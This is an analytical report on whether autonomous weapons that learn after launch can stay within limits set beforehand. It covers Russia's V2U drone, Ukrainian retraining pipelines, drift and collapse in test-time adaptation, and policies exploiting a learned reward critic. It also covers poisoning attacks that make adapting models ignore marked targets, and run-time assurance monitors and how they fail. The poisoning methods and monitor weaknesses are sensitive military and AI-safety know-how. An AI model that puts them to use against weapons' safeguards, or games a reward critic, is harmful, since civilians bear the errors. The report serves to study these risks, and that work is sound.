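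Specialists on Ukraine believed something close to that in early 2025. Kateryna Bondar, who also wrote the CSIS study, told Nover in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not on the battlefield yet. A year later she concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded one, the V2U, a small propeller drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres.

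The evidence comes mostly from Ukrainian specialists who took captured V2Us apart. Drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have communicated with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. They carried a Jetson Orin, a compact computer that the American company Nvidia sells for running neural networks, and a laser altimeter for flying low without satellite navigation. The software reportedly includes a trained version of YOLOv5, a freely available network that finds objects in images.

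Without a modem, nobody could direct the drone after launch, but it might still be flying to fixed coordinates rather than selecting targets. Its recognition network and reported behaviour make selection more likely. In one reported case in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route on detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But that was before the modems disappeared, so if those seven were built like the drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July, somebody may have been guiding them. The best evidence that the V2U selects targets therefore comes from a different batch than the best evidence that nobody could direct it. Much of the evidence also comes from one side in the war, although Bondar checked her findings against interviews with soldiers and foreign experts. Overall, it seems likely, but not certain, that the V2U selects targets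 without human direction.

Bondar also describes V2Us flying in groups of six or seven and regrouping after air defences shoot one down. She suggests that they may recognise one another by markings on their wings, but says this is an inference.

A drone that leaves its route because its camera picks up a crowd would not be learning, since it can do this with a frozen model, which does not change during use.

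The case against Hepworth and colleagues doesn't depend on the V2U, because for years the Harpy has searched for radars that nobody individually chose. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that weapons able to select and attack targets have existed for decades. Besides the Harpy, they cite the Brimstone anti-tank missile and the American LRASM, an anti-ship missile that can pick out particular vessels in a group. These weapons meet the US military's definition of an autonomous weapon, which Hepworth and colleagues quote.

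The claim is more plausible if "fully autonomous" means a weapon that receives a broad goal and works out its own plan of attack. Wood and colleagues describe such weapons as still under development. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted test exists for what counts as fully autonomous, which makes their claim hard to refute and not very informative. The word "successfully" is also hard to apply. Bondar reports that Russia keeps using the V2U despite civilian casualties, and nobody outside the Russian forces can say whether its users regard those attacks as failures.

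### Retraining between missions

When Russian forces moved across northern Ukraine in 2022, volunteers trained software to recognise their vehicles in footage from fixed cameras beside main roads. After the Russians withdrew from the north, few of their vehicles passed the cameras, and the models lost much of their use. The new footage came from drones, which showed equipment at different angles, sizes and resolutions, so the team had to start building training data again. An army that has been through this can easily see the appeal of software that adapts to such changes by itself.

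The team, working as the Avengers group within Ukraine's defence ministry, instead built a system for offline learning. People label vehicles in the military's footage according to common rules, with some help from software. Engineers then train small models, each for one type of footage, because these have proved more accurate than one large model for all footage. They test the models on images kept out of the training data, including images of tanks in bushes, under camouflage and behind anti-drone nets. Approved drone companies can train their own recognisers on selected footage inside the ministry's protected system. CSIS reports that companies frequently retrain their drones' recognisers as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys.

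The source doesn't state how long one round of retraining takes for a weapon. The nearest figure comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound for training, and later updates all the stations remotely. The week covers only the recording, and Zvook is a sensor network, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast an attack drone can get a new recogniser.

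The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt offers a system, Mushtra-E, that would bring retraining closer to the front. It takes in imagery from the user's own aircraft, checks it, retrains the recognition network and sends out the new version. Bondar describes versions of the system for permanent airbases, field units and air force headquarters. This is offline learning, since the weights change on the ground between flights. But the system automates the whole cycle, and the public description doesn't make clear whether a person has to approve the new model before it goes into an aircraft. If nobody does, the commander who launches the next drone knows little more about it than if it had retrained itself in the air.

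Mushtra-E may not matter much in practice. Kronshtadt had been advertising drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no sign that it ever fielded any. Ukrainian specialists who examined the company's Orion drone found it lacked the computing hardware that onboard AI usually needs. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

One passage in the CSIS study says that machine learning allows drones to learn from each operation and improve their targeting through reinforcement learning. This sounds like onboard learning, but it most likely means that engineers learn from each operation and retrain the software. The passage gives no example, and the study goes on to say that the technology on the battlefield is limited to basic object recognition and tracking.

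### Reported performance and known failures

According to CSIS, autonomous guidance over the last stretch of flight raises the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. An army that used to send eight or nine drones at a target may now need one or two. These numbers come from interviews, not trials, and the lower range is for an average pilot. Highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 per cent by hand, so they gain less. The standard for a hit is also loose, since operators expect the drone to land within what they call a reasonable radius. The VGI-9 can reach a tank but cannot guarantee a strike on its weak spot.

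According to CSIS, the software recognises targets in combat at an average range of about 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, and at 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. ZIR's manufacturer says that its system is accurate to about 90 centimetres and can operate alone up to 3 kilometres from the target, and that the software can tell infantry, tanks and artillery from civilian cars and minivans. None of these figures measures how often the software mistakes a minivan for a military vehicle, which is what a commander deciding whether to use it near a road would most need to know.

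Fog, snow, darkness and dense streets make recognition worse. Decoys are a particular problem, and the CSIS study is inconsistent about them. Its summary says AI can counter decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but a later chapter describes inflatable tanks confusing both algorithms and human operators. Both can be true at different times if one side retrains its algorithms to recognise the other side's decoys and new decoys then fool them again.

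Wood and colleagues raise a doubt about training data. South Korea's Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile that can lock on to a stationary target without its operator in an emergency, is advertised in reports as having been trained on more than 800,000 images. They point out that this many images would make a little over nine hours of film at 24 frames a second. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as they partly concede, because successive frames of a film are nearly identical, while engineers probably choose still images for their variety. Still, a buyer can learn very little from the number of images alone about how the missile would perform against a vehicle under a net.

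Skydio, an American company, designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. The X2 could not switch radio frequencies, so it lost contact and range in Ukraine. Skydio needed more than 30 visits to the country to develop the X2's successor. Shield AI's V-BAT, another American reconnaissance drone, passed a test in 2024 against seven jammers running at once.

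### Programmes that aim at more autonomy

Ukraine says it aims to replace soldiers in direct combat with machines while people keep the decision to attack. In early 2025, AI-equipped drones were still a tiny part of its arsenal. The army had started buying 10,000 of them in 2024, when the country built nearly 2 million drones. The industry wants drones to do more on their own. The Fourth Law, for example, plans to follow last-mile guidance with automatic bombing, automatic target recognition, navigation without satellites, and take-off and landing without a pilot. A soldier would then mark a point on a map, and the drone would fly there in radio silence, drop its bomb and return. Automatic bombing and target recognition were already being tested. Such a drone would be an autonomous weapon if it found its own targets at the marked point, and because it would return, it could also bring back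 footage for retraining.

In December 2024, Ukrainian military sources claimed that Russia had begun fitting AI to the Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone, according to Bondar's *Inside Russia’s plan to build autonomous drone swarms*. "AI" here could mean anything from better navigation to target selection.

The larger projects are aircraft, including Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma, uncrewed jets that their manufacturers intend to perform a range of tasks autonomously. Most such aircraft are meant to fly under the command of a human pilot nearby. In Germany, Helsing tested its Centaur software on a Swedish Gripen E fighter. The software flew mock air combat against a piloted Gripen while a human on board supervised it. Helsing says the software can acquire decades' worth of virtual air combat experience in 24 hours. This is reinforcement learning in a simulator, and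 the company's claim does not imply that the software's weights change in flight.

China publicly supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but that doesn't show what software its drones use. Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria China attached to the ban technologically and logically implausible.

In the United States, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, with the drone only delivering the force. If so, looking for learning inside individual drones could miss it. Retraining one program on a server could change which targets a hundred drones attack, even if the model in each drone stayed the same.

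### What secrecy could hide

Wood and colleagues warn that much about new weapons is classified and that parts of their own account rest on educated guesses. A News notes that even after an attack, public information does not always show how much people were involved.

Examiners can open a captured drone to check whether it has a modem, but confirming that it doesn't learn is much harder. They would have to read its software, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt theirs so that an enemy who captures a drone can't copy it. One sign of learning would be a program that can write new weights during flight. Another would be different weights in two captured drones that left the factory with the same software version. That comparison requires at least two intact computers, which are hard to recover because the drones are designed to blow themselves up.

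The better-equipped drones may have enough computing power for limited learning in flight. *AdaptFly* put the minimum for adapting by gradient steps in real time at about 10 trillion operations per second. Nvidia rates even the smallest Jetson Orin modules at 20 trillion or more. That rating is for running networks at low numerical precision, and training needs more exact arithmetic, so the real margin is smaller. A V2U might still have enough capacity to adjust a small part of its recogniser in flight. But its builders may have little reason to make it do so, because a one-way flight of 40 to 60 kilometres leaves little time for an adjustment to help. Learning would be more useful in reconnaissance drones and other machines that stay out for hours or return for another mission. The V2U already has a reconnaissance version, with extra batteries in place of the warhead and a parachute for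 landing.

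## How could learning undo limits set before launch?

Learning can change what a weapon classifies as a permitted target, or which actions it repeats, while every mission parameter stays the same. There is no publicly confirmed case in a weapon, so the evidence comes from image classifiers, a robot arm and simulated aerial images, where researchers know the correct answers and can count the system's mistakes.

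### Drift

A recogniser that trains on its own guesses needs some figure to improve, and a common choice is its own certainty. Tent, a method on which many later ones build, adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its answers:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability that the network gives to each possible answer, and H, the entropy, is high when the network is undecided. Suppose it gives an object a 60 per cent chance of being a rocket launcher and a 40 per cent chance of being a lorry. The entropy is 0.67. It would be 0.33 at either 90 and 10 per cent or 10 and 90, regardless of which answer is correct. But a gradient step starts from the network's current probabilities, and from 60 per cent it reduces entropy by raising the probability of "launcher". If the object is a lorry, the network becomes more confident in the wrong answer. It may then give the next similar lorry a 63 per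 cent chance of being a launcher and adjust its weights further in the same direction.

Researchers have seen models get worse as they keep learning. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) tested Tent, a method that adjusts a model while it is in use, on 15 kinds of image damage in a row. Tent got 37.2 per cent of the images wrong under the first kind and 90.4 per cent under the last. A second test, on street scenes, largely rules out harder images as the explanation, because it repeated the same four conditions ten times. Tent's score for outlining objects correctly fell in all four, from 69.0 to 61.8 in the first and from 40.2 to 29.8 in the second. The paper's own method, CoTTA, improved over time.

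CoTTA's success did not last when it was tested for longer. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a test with 7.5 million images per run, ten times the usual length, in which one disturbance fades into the next, as fog might turn to rain. All but one of the leading methods ended up less accurate than the same network left frozen. On the easiest version, CoTTA got 14.9 per cent right and the frozen network 34.1 per cent. Another method, ETA, got 43.8 per cent right on the shorter test, against 18.0 for the frozen network, so a manufacturer that ran only that test would have approved it. On the long test at medium difficulty, ETA got 1.1 per cent right, against 17.3 for the frozen network.

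This matters more the longer the weapon is out. A camera taking 25 pictures a second needs about 83 hours to collect 7.5 million. A one-way drone flies for far less time than that, but a patrol boat can easily stay out that long. The conversion is rough because successive video frames resemble each other much more than the test images did, and because some methods failed long before the end of the test.

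*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes the last stage, model collapse, in which the network gives the same few answers whatever it sees. In one of the paper's runs, the variety of answers shrank abruptly, so an observer could not have relied on a gradual decline as a warning. For a weapon, the consequences would depend on which answers remained. A drone that classified everything as a lorry would return without firing, while one that classified everything as a rocket launcher would attack the first thing it met.

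Something similar can happen to a weapon that follows a target a person has chosen. A tracker searches near where it last found the object, so an error in one frame becomes the starting point for the next. *Test-Time Selective Adaptation for Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking with Token Shift* (2026) identifies this buildup of errors as a problem in tracking from drones. It argues that most existing learning methods make too little use of where the object is and how its position changes between frames.

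### A worked example

A weapon can do great harm well before its recogniser fails completely. In this invented example, a drone patrols a road used by 2,000 civilian and 20 military vehicles during its mission. At launch, its recogniser wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the civilian vehicles and correctly flags 90 per cent of the military ones. After some hours of learning, both rates are higher.

| | Civilian vehicles flagged | Military vehicles flagged | Share of targets that are wrong |
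|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0.1% of 2,000 = 2 | 90% of 20 = 18 | 2 of 20 = 10% |
| After drift | 1% of 2,000 = 20 | 95% of 20 = 19 | 20 of 39 = 51% |

The recogniser still correctly identifies 99 per cent of civilian vehicles, and it has become better at finding military ones. But civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by a hundred to one on this road, so a small change in how the drone treats them outweighs the gain in finding military ones. Anyone who counted only the military vehicles it found would miss this and report an improvement.

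The drone has stayed inside its area, kept to its hours, and made no more attacks than the commander allowed. The limit on attacks caps the total harm. But if the commander permitted five attacks per mission and the drone chose at random among the vehicles it flagged, it would hit about one civilian vehicle every two missions before the drift, and two or three every mission afterwards.

By the same arithmetic, learning can also reduce the share of wrong targets. If the false-alarm rate had fallen to 0.05 per cent and the drone still found 18 military vehicles, it would have flagged one civilian vehicle, and about 5 per cent of its targets would have been wrong.

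### Counting hits

Drift can occur without a reward, but a weapon that learns from the outcomes of its attacks needs one, and its designer has to choose something the machine can measure. Confirmed hits are an obvious candidate, and armies already collect them. Ukraine's defence ministry recorded 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, according to Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*. Troops upload the footage, and specialists verify it. Averre adds that the collection also helps AI systems learn what works. A hit means that the drone struck its designated target. It doesn't establish that the target was destroyed, or that attacking it was useful or lawful.

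Ukraine's points scheme for drone units shows how people respond to such a measure. Units earn points for verified results and spend them on equipment. In mid-2025, a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. A soldier who gave his name as Dymytro complained that units would deliberately attack already disabled vehicles because the strikes still earned points. This is one man's complaint, and other soldiers liked the scheme, but it is what one would expect when a scheme meant to weaken the enemy rewards the strike itself.

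The ministry can correct its points system because people in Kyiv watch the footage and change the point values. In December 2026, Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* reported the latest change, for short-range air defence units. A weapon without a communications link would keep learning from the reward set before launch.

The clearest experiment on machines is in *CriticHack*, where Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from a second network that estimated from pictures whether each attempt had succeeded. On a real robot arm, this training raised the share of attempts that opened the correct drawer from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent, but it also raised the share that failed by opening a different drawer from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent. When they instead trained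 the policy on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose to 20.0 per cent and wrong-drawer failures rose only slightly, to 10.0 per cent.

Two ordinary checks had missed the problem. The success rate was rising, and the scoring network appeared accurate. It scored 0.85 at telling successes from failures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is a coin toss. But in most failures the arm achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. The network scored 0.54 at telling a success from an attempt on the wrong drawer.

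Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for what this kind of training tends towards:

new share ∝ old share × e^(score/β)

Each type of outcome becomes more or less frequent according to its score, and β sets how far training may move the policy from where it began. In an invented example, 20 per cent of attempts succeed at the start, 15 per cent open the wrong drawer and 65 per cent achieve nothing, and the scoring network gives these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.1. With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the three shares by about 4.95, 4.48 and 1.22. Scaled to add up to 100, they become 40, 27 and 32 per cent. Success doubles, and the wrong drawer nearly doubles too, although the scoring network ranks it below success. A mistake only has to score better than the outcomes it replaces to become more common. The researchers used this rule to predict which of three arrangements of blocks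 would go wrong in a stacking task, and the share of wrong stacks in that arrangement rose from 20 to 69 per cent.

A recogniser that rates a burning civilian lorry almost as highly as a burning military one would create the same conditions. The drone's hit rate would rise, and so would its attacks on lorries. This is less likely to happen within a single flight, because a drone with five munitions gets only five attempts, while the policy had 5,040 in each training run. The danger is greater where a weapon practises in an onboard simulator, or where engineers retrain a whole fleet's software offline on months of footage. It is also unclear how soon the problem would start. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring robots' behaviour, research has hardly begun on how far a robot can optimise against such a score before the score stops reflecting how well it does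 the task.

### An enemy who supplies the examples

In war, the enemy chooses much of what a weapon's camera sees. Decoys such as the inflatable tanks in Ukraine already fool frozen recognisers, which do not learn after launch. Wasting a munition on a decoy does not change how a frozen recogniser classifies the next object. If the recogniser learns in the field, however, its mistake about a decoy may change how it classifies later objects, so that it misjudges real vehicles the enemy has not altered. Researchers call this effect poisoning.

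In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) used doctored images to attack four methods that let a model keep learning during use. A handful of these images cut one model's accuracy from about 75% to about 40%. The attackers could not see the model's weights or its answers, but they knew roughly what its training data looked like. The team also tested four defences, and none was effective. The damage spreads beyond the doctored images because every image passes through the same weights, which is why *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) measures an attack by the errors the model then makes on other people's harmless images.

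An enemy might prefer a narrower effect. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) studies attacks in which the model misclassifies only objects that carry a mark chosen by the attacker. An army would struggle to notice the fault if a weapon ignored one marked column of vehicles but otherwise performed well.

These laboratory results probably overstate what an enemy could do today. Cong and colleagues altered digital images and fed them straight to the model. In the field, an enemy would have to get the same effect with paint, netting or heat, through a moving camera at an unknown distance, and would need to know that the weapon was learning. The enemy would also have very little time if the weapon destroys itself at the end of a short flight, but much more if it is a boat that monitors the same harbour for a week.

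### One fleet, many weapons

Suppose eight drones leave a depot with identical software. Four spend the day in fog and four in dust, and each adjusts to what it sees. By evening, each drone has a different version of the recognition software, and the army hasn't tested any of them.

The long-stream tests give some idea of how far copies might diverge. Press and colleagues ran each method nine times at each level of difficulty, starting from the same network and changing only the order of the disturbances and how fast they changed. Two drones on different roads would also meet different sequences of events. One method averaged 22.2 per cent on the easiest level, with a spread of 18.4 points either way. Other methods varied by less than a point, so divergence on this scale is avoidable.

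Mistakes are harder to investigate when each drone learns separately. If a drone with frozen software hits an ambulance, engineers can load the same version onto a test rig, show it pictures of the ambulance and find out why. If the drone had been learning, they would need the weights it held at that moment, and a loitering munition destroys its weights when it attacks. They also couldn't tell from one drone's mistake whether the others in its group would make it.

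However, identical weapons share every weakness, so an enemy who finds one decoy that works can use it against all of them. If eight recognisers have come to differ, the same decoy may not work on all of them.

The drones could stay alike by exchanging what they learn, as *AdaptFly* proposes, but then a bad lesson can spread too. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) examines this kind of threat in shared systems in which many devices each adapt. It notes that adapting without labels is attractive there because it can take so little computing, but that the lack of labels also gives an attacker a way in. An army therefore has to choose between errors that stay in one weapon, where nobody may notice them, and errors that reach every weapon. Weapons without a link can't exchange anything until they return, so they would diverge for at least the length of a mission.

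### What the operator still believes

People set limits according to what they think a weapon will do. For example, an operator who has flown a drone for a month knows that it ignores vehicles under camouflage nets, so she draws the search area close to a village where farmers cover their tractors with netting. If the drone learned on yesterday's flight to attack netted shapes, that search area now puts the farmers at risk, even though nobody has changed the drone's orders or misapplied them.

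Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that unpredictability arises between a learning weapon and its human controller as well as between the weapon and its surroundings. This mechanism has the weakest evidence behind it, because Hua's point is a legal argument rather than a measurement, and there seems to be no published experiment on how quickly a crew's understanding of a learning weapon goes out of date.

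Research on drift gives two reasons to doubt a weapon's own reports of how well it is doing, whether it sends them over a link or delivers them on its return. A method like Tent raises the network's confidence in every answer, right or wrong, so average confidence could climb from 80 to 95 per cent while accuracy fell. The mix of answers can also mislead. If a drone reports that nearly everything it saw was a military vehicle, its recogniser may have collapsed into giving almost everything the same label, or the drone may have flown over a tank column. Lim and colleagues point out that software cannot distinguish these cases without the true labels. An operator would therefore need somebody to check a sample of the pictures.

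### Frozen models fail too

Fixing the weights keeps the software as it was tested, but conditions in the field can still differ from those in the tests. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, a study with American military funding, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on simulated aerial images of a city in clear weather. In those conditions, 75 per cent of its detections were correct, compared with 16 per cent in the hardest of three mixtures of rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. The share of objects present that it found fell from 62 to 14 per cent. Detectors trained on a single kind of bad weather did better in the same mixture, with 40 to 46 per cent of their detections correct.

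The clear-weather detector had learned nothing since launch, yet a larger share of its reports were wrong than the drifting drone's in the invented example. A commander who relied on the clear-weather figure would have been badly misled. A frozen weapon is predictable only in the conditions its testers tried, so unpredictability alone can't be the objection to learning. With a frozen weapon, an army can at least add bad weather to the tests.

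Learning can also restore much of the accuracy lost when conditions change. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared a frozen image classifier with three learning versions under 75 combinations of image damage and severity. On average, the learning versions were 12 to 13 percentage points more accurate. Under the most severe damage, one of them, Tent, raised accuracy from 56.5 to 81.4 per cent. Each learning version did worse than the frozen one in only six or seven combinations. These were mostly mild changes, such as light fog or slightly increased brightness, in which the frozen classifier was already right at least 90 per cent of the time. Gains were smallest for weather effects, at about 5 points, which is less encouraging for a drone than the average.

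This is the same Tent method whose error rate climbed to 90 per cent in the earlier work. Guha Majumdar and Saha reset it for each of the 75 combinations, so errors could not build up from one to the next. They also ran it on a continuous stream and saw no collapse, but that stream lasted 256 batches of images, while the runs by Press and colleagues lasted more than 100,000. Both results can be true if learning helps for a while and then does harm.

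Hua goes furthest in defending learning weapons. She argues that they might one day follow the law of armed conflict better than people do, that requiring human approval before every attack could then lead to civilian deaths, and that designers might program such a weapon to minimise civilian harm. Her example of what learning can do is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a weapon programmed to minimise civilian harm would have to measure that harm with its own camera, which raises the same problem as the drawers and lorries. Her argument would be much stronger for a weapon whose mistakes people reviewed between missions.

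What would decide between the two is a direct comparison, in which a frozen and a learning version of one recogniser go through the same changes of conditions, for as long as a mission lasts and in several different orders. For image classification, such comparisons exist. Lim and colleagues ran a frozen network and 14 learning versions of it through the long test with blended disturbances. The percentages of images they classified correctly were:

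| Difficulty | Frozen | Best learning version | Worst learning version | Learning versions that beat the frozen one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33.9 | 51.4 | 1.6 | 10 of 14 |
| Medium | 16.9 | 42.8 | 0.7 | 10 of 14 |
| Hard | 1.3 | 22.2 | 0.1 | 7 of 14 |

Six of the 14 did better than the frozen network at every level, a clear advance on the results of 2023. The best was the team's own method, which returns part of the network to its original weights when its answers become suspiciously uniform. The gap between the best and worst versions is much wider than the gap between either and the frozen network on the easy level, so the method used matters more than whether the network learns at all. The advantage over the frozen network was smaller with a better starting network. A more modern design got 54.9 per cent right on the easy level when frozen, and the team's method raised that by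 about 7 points, compared with about 18 for the older design.

The comparison is still missing for weapons. Ngu and colleagues released their aerial pictures partly so that others could test learning methods on them, but did not test a learning version themselves. A drone also needs a detector as well as a classifier, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection under changed conditions, describes learning during use as established for classification but "barely explored" for detection. Most published scores are averages over all kinds of object. A commander would need the hourly false-alarm rate for civilian vehicles, in the worst run as well as on average, because a drone sent over a village might perform as badly as the worst run.

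## Can fixed technical limits hold while the weapon learns?

Fixed limits can hold while a weapon learns if they concern something the weapon can measure, such as its position, the time or the number of rounds it has left. Separate software that never learns can enforce these limits, however much the learning software changes. The protection is much weaker when a limit depends on identifying the object in front of the camera.

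### A monitor and a backup

Engineers call the main method run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as a filter between a controller that nobody can fully verify and the machine that it controls. Several times a second, the system goes through three steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as flying on at the present speed.
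2. A monitor predicts where that action would take the machine, and whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep it inside the limit from there.
3. If so, the action goes ahead unchanged. If not, the backup takes over. It is a simple manoeuvre, such as braking, that engineers tested beforehand.

The monitor has to predict violations because a machine can still be within a limit when it can no longer avoid breaking it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour.

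Suppose a drone with four propellers may not cross a line on the map. It is flying towards the line at 30 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate:

30² ÷ (2 × 5) = 90 metres

If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, the drone travels another 6 metres before it starts to slow. If its position could be wrong by 10 metres, the monitor must add that too. Together with the 90 metres needed for braking, this means the backup must take over from the learned controller 106 metres before the line.

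Now suppose the controller learns during the flight to go faster, and reaches 40 metres per second. The braking distance grows to 160 metres, and the delay and position error bring the total to 178 metres. The monitor uses the same formula and steps in earlier. The formula uses speed and position but not the controller's weights, so it works equally well after the controller has changed. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when somebody alters the main controller, which is the method's main advantage for a weapon that alters its own controller.

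An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup has to be a turn. The radius of a level turn is v² ÷ (g × tan φ), where v is speed, g is gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 50 metres per second and a 45-degree bank, the radius is about 255 metres, so an aeroplane heading straight for the line gets that much closer before it is flying parallel to the line.

This calculation depends on the braking figure being right. If a tailwind cut the drone's braking to 4 metres per second squared, it would need 112.5 metres to stop instead of 90, and could cross the line by more than 20 metres. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee calculated from a model is invalid when the real machine differs significantly from it. Engineers can allow for the worst wind they expect, but the drone will then stop earlier than necessary on most days. The backup also needs its own flight software, because if it relied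 on the adapting controller to brake, learning could change the braking figure.

If the monitor has the wrong position for the drone, it will enforce the boundary in the wrong place. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend checking that each sensor is still reporting and that its readings are plausible. Those checks may matter more than the formula in a war with as much jamming as Ukraine's.

### What happened in real aircraft

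The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, supervises human pilots and has flown on American F-16 fighters since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system contains no neural network, but considers run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify aircraft that neural networks fly.

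The designers of the F-16 system ranked avoiding collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Similarly, if a monitor keeps turning an army's drones back unnecessarily, the army may loosen the limits.

Learned controllers have flown in the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The Air Current reports that the aircraft has a system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s, which monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft gets close to one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The school left this system unchanged when it installed machine-learning agents in late 2022. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team then changed more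 than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and the agents flew mock dogfights that brought the X-62A within 2,000 feet of a piloted F-16.

This is the strongest practical evidence that an old, fixed monitor can supervise a controller that keeps changing. But people made those changes, and the published accounts don't mention agents altering their own weights in flight. Also, a pilot took over each time the monitor tripped, which can't happen in an uncrewed weapon with no link to an operator.

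An automatic backup has flown in the same aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, replaced the sudden switch with a gradual one:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the safety margin. It reaches zero at the last moment when the backup, a level 180-degree turn, can still keep the aircraft inside its limits. The constant β sets how late the system steps in. When β is 1, the backup has 5 per cent of the control at h = 3, half at h = 0.7 and all of it at h = 0.

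In September 2024, over five flights and 14 tests, a pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed behind its boundary and between its altitude floor and ceiling, which in one test were 18,700 and 22,700 feet. It briefly exceeded the 4 g acceleration limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the modelled ones. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. In other tests, a small drone travelling at over 100 kilometres per hour, nearly the speed of the drone in the worked example, stopped without crossing its boundary.

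These are good results, though Singletary co-founded and runs a company that develops such systems. They also come from tests with a human pilot. A stubborn pilot is a fair stand-in for a bad controller, since the formula treats all commands alike, but a pilot tries only a few things in a week of flying. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related system with a neural network in the pilot's place, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed the hazards of a planned flight test that would use a neural network as wingman and keep a safety pilot on board.

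The X-62A's controllers have since taken on tasks closer to combat. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent, steering by the aircraft's own sensor, intercepted a live target 27 times in eight flights. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes missile-evasion software that test pilots can disengage. The work most relevant to a weapon's mission parameters is reported in Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. In April 2026, a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS tested safety rules meant to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by their users. The Air Force has announced the test but has not said how well the rules worked.

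The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) is developing the same kind of filter for satellites whose controllers learn by trial and error. AFRL's *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS)* describes the project's aims but reports no results. No public flight test seems to have combined a controller that learns on board, an automatic backup and an uncrewed aircraft.

### Freezing the recogniser

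A position monitor does not prevent drift in what the weapon treats as a target. The simplest remedy is to let flight control adapt but keep target recognition frozen. The drone could keep re-estimating the wind, as Neural-Fly did with its 12 coefficients, while the recogniser's weights are stored in memory that the learning software cannot write to.

Before each attack, the weapon can also calculate a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights, and hold fire if it differs from the one the testers recorded. A match shows that the recogniser is the one they tested, but not that it works well. If the network also has a memory of recent images, the checksum doesn't cover it, so designers have to clear that memory between targets or include its effects in the tests.

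The army gives up any improvement the recogniser might have made by learning. If fog halves the recogniser's accuracy, it stays that low until the fog lifts or the drone returns to base.

### Capping how far it can change

Designers who want the recogniser to adapt a little can cap the changes to its weights. The cap has to apply to the total distance from the approved version, because a thousand updates of 0.001 each can move a weight by 1. Even that cap is a poor guide to behaviour, since a small change in the weights can push a borderline object's score over the threshold for attack.

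*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that calculates a permitted range for each weight before any updating. With any combination of weights within these ranges, the model still reaches a required accuracy on the original task. If a weight's range is 0.75 to 0.83 and a gradient step would move it from 0.80 to 0.86, the software sets it to 0.83 instead.

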